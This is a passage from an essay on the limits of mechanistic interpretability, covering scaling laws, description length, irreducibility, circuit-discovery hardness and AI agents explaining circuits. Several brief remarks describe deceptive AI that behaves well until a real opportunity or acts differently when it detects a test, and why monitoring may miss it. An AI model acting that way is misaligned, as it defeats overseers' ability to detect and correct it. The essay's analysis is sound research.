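and that models learn the most common skills first. A model that has learned n skills still makes errors whenever it needs one of the others. Adding up their frequencies gives

excess loss ∝ Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α.

If each skill takes about the same number of parameters, the number of skills n is proportional to the model's size N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. Real language models follow a smooth curve of this kind, with α usually around 0.1 or less. When α is 0.1, halving the excess loss takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many skills.

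This would reconcile some of the evidence on both sides of the argument about complexity. A person might understand any one skill in an afternoon, but if the skills have little in common, the shortest description of the model is a list of all of them, and it grows with every improvement. The model would then be incompressible in the way Lillicrap and Kording described.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of many small tasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each task abruptly, with the common ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly. In the Pythia language models, the loss on some tokens also fell suddenly once a model was large enough. On many others it fell gradually, which could mean that predicting them takes several skills, or that the skills are not discrete. They also grouped tokens by how training on them would change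 a model's weights. Some groups matched recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list, but the method would produce groups even if the model had no separate skills.

The smooth curve is weak evidence by itself, because other theories predict the same shape without assuming separate skills. The results on factual storage fit the separate-skills model better, since larger language models answer questions about more obscure facts. Small models' rapid progress in reasoning fits less well, and suggests that the number of parameters a skill requires can fall as training improves.

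Parameter decomposition offers some direct evidence that skills are separable. Bushnaq and colleagues found several parts of a language model that are active almost only at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the output of one part so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face, with limited effects on other text. However, they deliberately chose an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

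Other results suggest that different skills use many of the same parts. Of the 150 parts that the adversarial search kept for "The princess lost her crown", 95 also appeared in the same positions for "The prince lost his crown". Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses the same addition features for sums and for unrelated text that requires adding. Haiku also shares more features between languages than a smaller model does.

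Sharing parts between skills makes the whole model shorter to describe than a list of separate skills, and the comparison between languages suggests sharing may increase with capability. It also makes any one skill harder to explain by itself, because other skills use the same parts and the model has to suppress competing answers.

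## Whether understanding needs a short description

If a capable model is a large collection of skills that share parts, even its shortest description may be very long. Premise 3 holds that people can understand only what has a short description, so it would put such a model beyond human understanding. A telephone directory is one counterexample, since people understand it despite its long description, but it only stores facts. A stronger counterexample would be a system with a long description and working parts that people understand. A system with a short description that nobody can understand would not refute the premise, but it would show that compressing a model is not enough to make it understandable.

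### Short rules with unpredictable results

Rule 30 is one of the cellular automata that language models failed to predict in Finzi and colleagues' experiment. Two conditions determine a cell's new value. The first is that its left-hand neighbour is 1, and the second is that the cell itself, its right-hand neighbour or both are 1. The new value is 1 if exactly one of these conditions holds. People can learn the rule in a minute, but nobody knows a much faster way to find a cell's value after a million steps than working through every step.

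Other rules allow shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start. This single comparison replaces more than 500,000 updates.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its future state takes about as much computation as the process itself. He conjectured that most cellular automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible, but few proofs exist. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one proven case among the 256 simplest rules, rule 110, which can carry out any computation given the right starting row.

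Even when a system has a short description, people may not be able to find it or use it. People understand rule 30 in the sense that they can explain why any cell changed, but they can't anticipate its results. Someone who has only a pseudorandom generator's output can't even find the generator's short description. A requential code is short compared with the network's weights, but people learn nothing about how the network works by reading it.

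### Long systems that divide into parts

The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, and no programmer knows them all. When a network card stops working, a programmer can find its driver, read a few thousand lines and repair it. Similarly, a lawyer with a question about a lease looks up the law on tenancies, follows the cross-references and ignores unrelated areas of law. A short description of the kernel or the law would leave out most of the details, yet people understand both well enough to use and repair them.

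Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands. A better version is that people can understand a long description only if they can answer each question by reading a short part of it. This requires an index and boundaries between the parts, so that, for example, a change to a driver rarely affects how the computer stores files. A trained network has no index, and its skills share many parts. This is the main difficulty for interpretability, and it could arise in a network with a description of any length.

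Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to define a good division into parts. They want parts that people can describe one at a time and that together reproduce the whole. They measure the length of such an explanation as

L = L(D) + Σ L(f) + L_int,

where L(D) is the number of bits needed to record how the parts connect, L(f) is the number needed to specify what part f computes, and L_int is the cost of relating the parts to concepts that the reader already has.

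Suppose a function has 20 yes-or-no inputs. A table of all its outputs takes about a million bits. If 19 two-input logic gates can compute the function, describing it that way takes fewer than 300 bits, because each gate needs 4 bits to specify its type and about 11 to record where its inputs come from. Dividing a system into parts that are too small makes the description longer again, because there are more connections to record.

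Nobody can calculate L_int, which depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a more concise description can be harder to interpret, but they find some reassurance in a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of parts, each with only a few inputs. However, logic gates already meet that condition, and a diagram of a trillion gates would not help anyone understand the function. The method also allows a small error in each part, and these errors can add up, as they did in the compact proofs about tiny networks.

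### Predicting an agent without running it

Even a complete, well-indexed account of a model might not let anyone predict its behaviour. Peter Park argues this in his 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability* by comparing AI agents with ecosystems. Ecologists can't reliably forecast the effects of an invasive species because they can't list in advance which features of the environment will matter, the species interact in complicated ways, and organisms create new conditions. Park expects all three difficulties to arise with a highly capable AI agent acting in the world. The agent and its environment would then be computationally irreducible, meaning that even with data from inside the network, the most efficient way to predict the agent's behaviour would be to run it in that exact environment.

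Park accepts that simplified models can make reliable predictions, but expects those predictions to be narrow. Fisher's principle, for example, explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, but little else about them. He would therefore put more trust in simple safeguards, such as limiting what an AI system can do, and in experiments under secure conditions. He cites the Human Brain Project, an expensive attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up, as a warning to projects that seek fine-grained understanding.

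A commenter on the essay replied that people can't predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but can still predict that it will win. AlphaZero's record against Stockfish would be enough to predict a win, though that record comes from running the program. The commenter was thinking of a case where researchers examine a network that has never played and find that it searches through possible moves and gives high values to winning positions. The researchers could then reasonably expect it to play well.

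Israeli and Goldenfeld show that an irreducible system can have predictable features. They divided the row of a cellular automaton into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, which discards detail. They then looked for a new rule that predicts the symbols. If C is the step that replaces blocks with symbols, f is the original rule and g is the new one, then for every starting row a,

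C(f applied N × t times to a) = g applied t times to C(a).

They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if one divides its row into blocks of three cells and marks a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. A solid run of 30 ones therefore loses a block from each end every three steps and is gone after 15 steps, whatever happens around it.

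Some of these predictions are useless. For rule 110, one simplified rule tracks only the pattern 01010, which the automaton never produces after the first step, so correctly predicting its absence gives us almost no information. Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to simplify 16 rules, including rule 30, and don't know whether more computing power would have helped.

A question with a short answer can still be hard. Whether a program will ever stop is a yes-or-no question, but no general method can answer it for every program. Whether an agent will ever deceive its users could be similarly hard to determine for some agents. The chess reply shows that irreducibility still allows useful predictions, but it doesn't show that these include the ones people most want.

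Other commenters thought that Park's argument would also imply that we can't predict people, who are at least as complicated as AI systems, but we do so all the time from their goals, habits and knowledge. Another objection was that irreducibility is a yes-or-no label for something that varies by degree. Simplified models work well in new situations in chemistry but often don't in ecology, and nobody can yet tell which field interpretability will resemble. Running the agent is also a poor test for deception, since an agent that waits for a real opportunity would behave well until it had one.

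One commenter defended Park by arguing that some harms might come from an agent's long interaction with the world, and that nobody could find these by studying the network alone. This is a real limit on interpretability, but it applies equally to a short program connected to the internet, so it has little to do with the length of a model's description.

### Networks as complex systems

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers have chosen the wrong level of description. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with large-scale patterns.

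They also make the argument in terms of length. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation were possible, they reason, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A summary might cover the main patterns, but it would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the risky ones.

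Their third argument is the field's track record. In a study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different dataset. Researchers at DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and their explanation worked less well when the question's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

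The argument from length works against a one-paragraph explanation of everything a model does, but hardly any researchers expect to find one. It is weaker against an indexed explanation that is gigabytes long. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. For example, the short explanations in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposed language model left out most of what the later training had added.

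Part of the track record that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe concerns other methods, such as saliency maps. These highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a classifier, but they barely change when researchers randomise some of its layers. Gauderis and colleagues classify them as surface-level explanations that give little insight into a network's mechanisms. But the complaint that explanations fail outside the examples used to find them also applies to circuits, as later work on pruned circuits has confirmed.

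Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. They support this approach by saying that models largely keep their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. That is true of some multiple-choice tests, but in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, removing a quarter of the layers nearly wiped out a model's ability to do school mathematics. The pattern for honesty is also a very short description, just a few thousand numbers, so it can miss unusual cases. Representation engineering can be useful without a full account of the network, but it loses detail too, which is Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection to mechanistic explanations.

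### Explanatory optimism

A network could divide neatly into parts and still use concepts that no person can grasp. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call these alien concepts. They differ from concepts that people don't have yet but might learn from good explanations. If alien concepts play a large part in a model's behaviour, mechanistic interpretability will fail, however good its methods become.

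Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both as conjectures, without arguing for either, and leave others to define the class of systems and how to measure "most".

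Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the idea on the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, and perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can understand any other's explanations. But universality doesn't guarantee speed. A person with pencil and paper could, in principle, carry out every step of a 27-billion-parameter model, but at one multiplication a second, a single token would take more than 800 years. Their conjecture allows people "sufficient time", memory aids and other tools, so it could be true even if nobody ever understood a large model in practice.

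The chess experiment with four grandmasters is among the few direct tests of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. Their improvement suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas. But Schut and colleagues had first discarded every candidate concept that they couldn't teach to a weaker network, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

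### Laws of training

Lillicrap and Kording advised studying how networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea into a research programme they call learning mechanics. They want mathematical laws that predict overall features of training, such as a network's final performance, without describing every weight. They emphasise typical behaviour over worst-case guarantees.

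Some laws of this kind already exist. In ordinary gradient training, the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and the batch size is the number of examples used per adjustment. If one doubles both and halves the number of steps, training often follows nearly the same path. For example, a run with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 and 10,000 steps should end up close to a run with a learning rate of 0.2, batches of 512 and 5,000 steps. Researchers have also worked out how to scale a network's settings with its width, so engineers can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Each of these rules can be stated in a sentence or two and applies to networks with billions of weights.

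Such laws can be short because they leave out what a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues compare their programme to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect a theory of training to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. A law that holds for every network trained a certain way can't be used to tell an honest model from a deceptive one trained the same way.

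The theory could still help interpretability researchers test their assumptions. They often assume, for example, that features correspond to directions in activation space, or that only a few parts matter on any one input. Simon and colleagues hope to derive the conditions under which these assumptions hold. A proof that training produces separable parts would be particularly relevant to premise 3, but nobody has one.

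### The difficulty of finding a circuit

A good explanation may exist but be too hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the time needed to find a circuit grows with network size. It analyses networks made only of MLP layers and treats a circuit as a set of neurons.

One of their problems is to find a sufficient circuit. Given a network M, an input x and a number u, find a circuit C of at most u neurons such that

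C(x) = M(x)

when all the other neurons are set to zero. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, so trying them all is hopeless. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Limiting the network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty. Nor can an efficient method guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, under standard assumptions.

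The problem is harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit may then be impractical, because it means ruling out a disagreement on every input, and 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. The difference between matching on some inputs and matching on all of them helps explain why circuits often work on the examples researchers used to find them but fail on others, as Drori's pronoun circuits did.

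Other searches are easy. A program can find neurons that respond to dogs by running the network on pictures with and without dogs and comparing each neuron's activity. It can also quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without. If the program deletes neurons in any fixed order, the output is right at the start and normally wrong once all of them are gone, so at some point deleting one more neuron must change it from right to wrong. By repeatedly halving the range, the program can find such a point in a network of a million neurons with about 20 runs. The neurons left just before that point form the circuit, but many of them may be unnecessary, since the method guarantees only that one is needed.

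One popular automated method removes components one at a time, as long as each removal does little harm. Adolfi and colleagues think this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why it gives interesting results without reliably finding the smallest circuit.

Checking every combination of neurons for redundancy becomes impractical as the number of neurons grows. To find out whether any combination of 20 supposedly irrelevant neurons affects an output, researchers can test all of the roughly one million combinations. With 200 neurons, there are about 10⁶⁰, too many to test, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues used an adversarial search instead.

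These results concern the worst case, the hardest networks anyone could construct, so trained networks might be easier. Scheduling and chip design also involve NP-complete problems, but programs called SAT solvers handle many large practical cases because those cases have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several circuit problems for a fixed set of inputs can be translated into the form that SAT solvers accept. The translation isn't available for the hardest problems about all inputs. They also note that the experimental evidence so far doesn't suggest that trained networks have such structure.

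People also don't need the smallest possible circuit. Gao and colleagues' 12-node circuit for closing quotation marks would have been nearly as easy to understand with 15 nodes. Training can change the network so that an ordinary search finds small circuits more often, as it did in those sparse models. Worst-case hardness rules out a single method that always succeeds, but it doesn't determine how often imperfect methods succeed on the networks people build.

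### How much description each purpose needs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right amount of detail in an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. They quote a saying from the interpretability community that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Three common purposes require very different amounts of description.

Explaining one output requires only the parts that affected it. In the decomposed language model, that meant about 205 parts per token. A person could read that many descriptions in an afternoon if someone had already written them. The explanation will be incomplete, as the adversarial tests of that model showed. It may still be enough to discover why a model made a mistake, because a reader can test the suspected cause by changing it.

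Detecting one property when it is present can take even less description. A readout with a few thousand numbers may pick up harmful intent in a request, and researchers can measure how often it is right without understanding how it works. Showing that a property is absent is much harder. Finding one mechanism for deception is enough to show that a model has it, but researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place. To rule out deception from the model's mechanisms alone, they would have to account for every part that could produce it, including combinations of parts. One part can also override another, as later layers sometimes did with the look-ahead mechanism in the chess network.

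A guarantee about a model's behaviour on all inputs requires the most detailed description of the model. Even for tiny networks that picked the largest of four numbers, short proofs guaranteed far less accuracy than the networks actually had. For a large language model, such a guarantee might need a description almost as large as the model.

Testing can provide a weaker assurance without any description of the model. If a model passes three million randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in a million inputs of that kind. This is little evidence about other kinds of inputs, or about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. A partial explanation can suggest which inputs to try. For example, the bracket-counting circuit led researchers to test long lists.

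Premise 3 is therefore close to the truth for guarantees, at least with current methods, and much too strong for explaining single outputs.

### AI systems as readers

So far, the amount people can read has limited how long a description can be, but AI systems read much faster. Ten thousand AI readers, each studying one feature a minute, would get through the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder in 50 hours. The same job would take one person more than a lifetime. A person could then ask the AI readers questions about the model without reading the whole catalogue of features.

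Barez and colleagues describe the standard automated procedure for explaining a single feature, which uses two models. One reads passages that activate the feature and proposes a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". The other uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the description's score depends on how well those predictions match the feature's actual activity. In 2026, researchers extended automation from single features to whole circuits, where an explanation also has to cover how the parts work together.

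Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested AI systems on circuits with known answers. They used 84 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known program, such as one that sorts a list or counts a symbol. An AI agent received the circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs. For each component, it examined the activations, proposed a hypothesis and wrote code to test it. If the test failed, it tried another hypothesis. The results with four models were:

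| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General role of a component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description of a component (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Purpose of the whole circuit | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The results in the first row are less impressive than they look, because there were only five roles to choose from and an agent that always gave the most common one would have scored 44%. The third row may also overstate how well the agents understood the circuits, because they could sometimes have worked out a circuit's purpose from the examples alone. The descriptions of components are closest to what an interpretability researcher needs, and even the best model's descriptions were, on average, only slightly better than partly correct.

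The better models usually proposed sensible hypotheses. They failed more often at testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code didn't work or they never reached a conclusion. In a test on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a circuit for adding three numbers. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do. But the circuits had about two components on average, and Khan and colleagues told the agents which components to examine.

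Circuits from published research are more realistic, but a model may have memorized their published explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that human researchers had explained. The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. The team then asked the model, without giving it any data, about one of the six circuits, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model listed the circuit's components and their roles from memory.

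A test of how much the agent relied on the evidence mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on this circuit hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. So the agent was using the evidence to some extent, but it may have relied on memory when the evidence was only moderately noisy. Designing its own experiments didn't clearly help the agent, since a model that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go did about as well.

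Haklay and colleagues also found errors in the human explanations. Researchers had labelled one component of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In a broader sample of text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. So when an agent disagrees with the experts, the agent isn't always wrong.

The team proposed a test that doesn't require a human answer for comparison. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good explanation should group heads that can be swapped. On all five tasks where the team applied this test, the experts' groups were more coherent than the agent's were on average, although the agent's groups were more coherent than random ones.

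Errors matter more as explanations get longer. If each description is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of ten descriptions is entirely right only about 35% of the time. The errors may not be independent, though, because the same AI system may misread similar parts in the same way. An otherwise good summary could then be wrong about the unusual cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about.

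A partial remedy is that checking an explanation can be easier than producing one. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that ties each hypothesis to specific tests and records the results. A person can inspect a sample of these records, choose new tests and estimate how often the descriptions are wrong. Barez and colleagues also discuss using several agents to catch one another's misleading explanations, though this works less well if the agents miss the same errors.

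With such help, nobody has to read a model's whole description, but people still have to understand the answers they receive and have grounds to trust them. Simon and colleagues think some human oversight will be necessary for safety unless people are willing to let AI systems police themselves. An AI reader that is a large, poorly understood network can't remove the need for human oversight, but people can test what it claims about a mechanism without understanding the reader, if its claims are specific enough.
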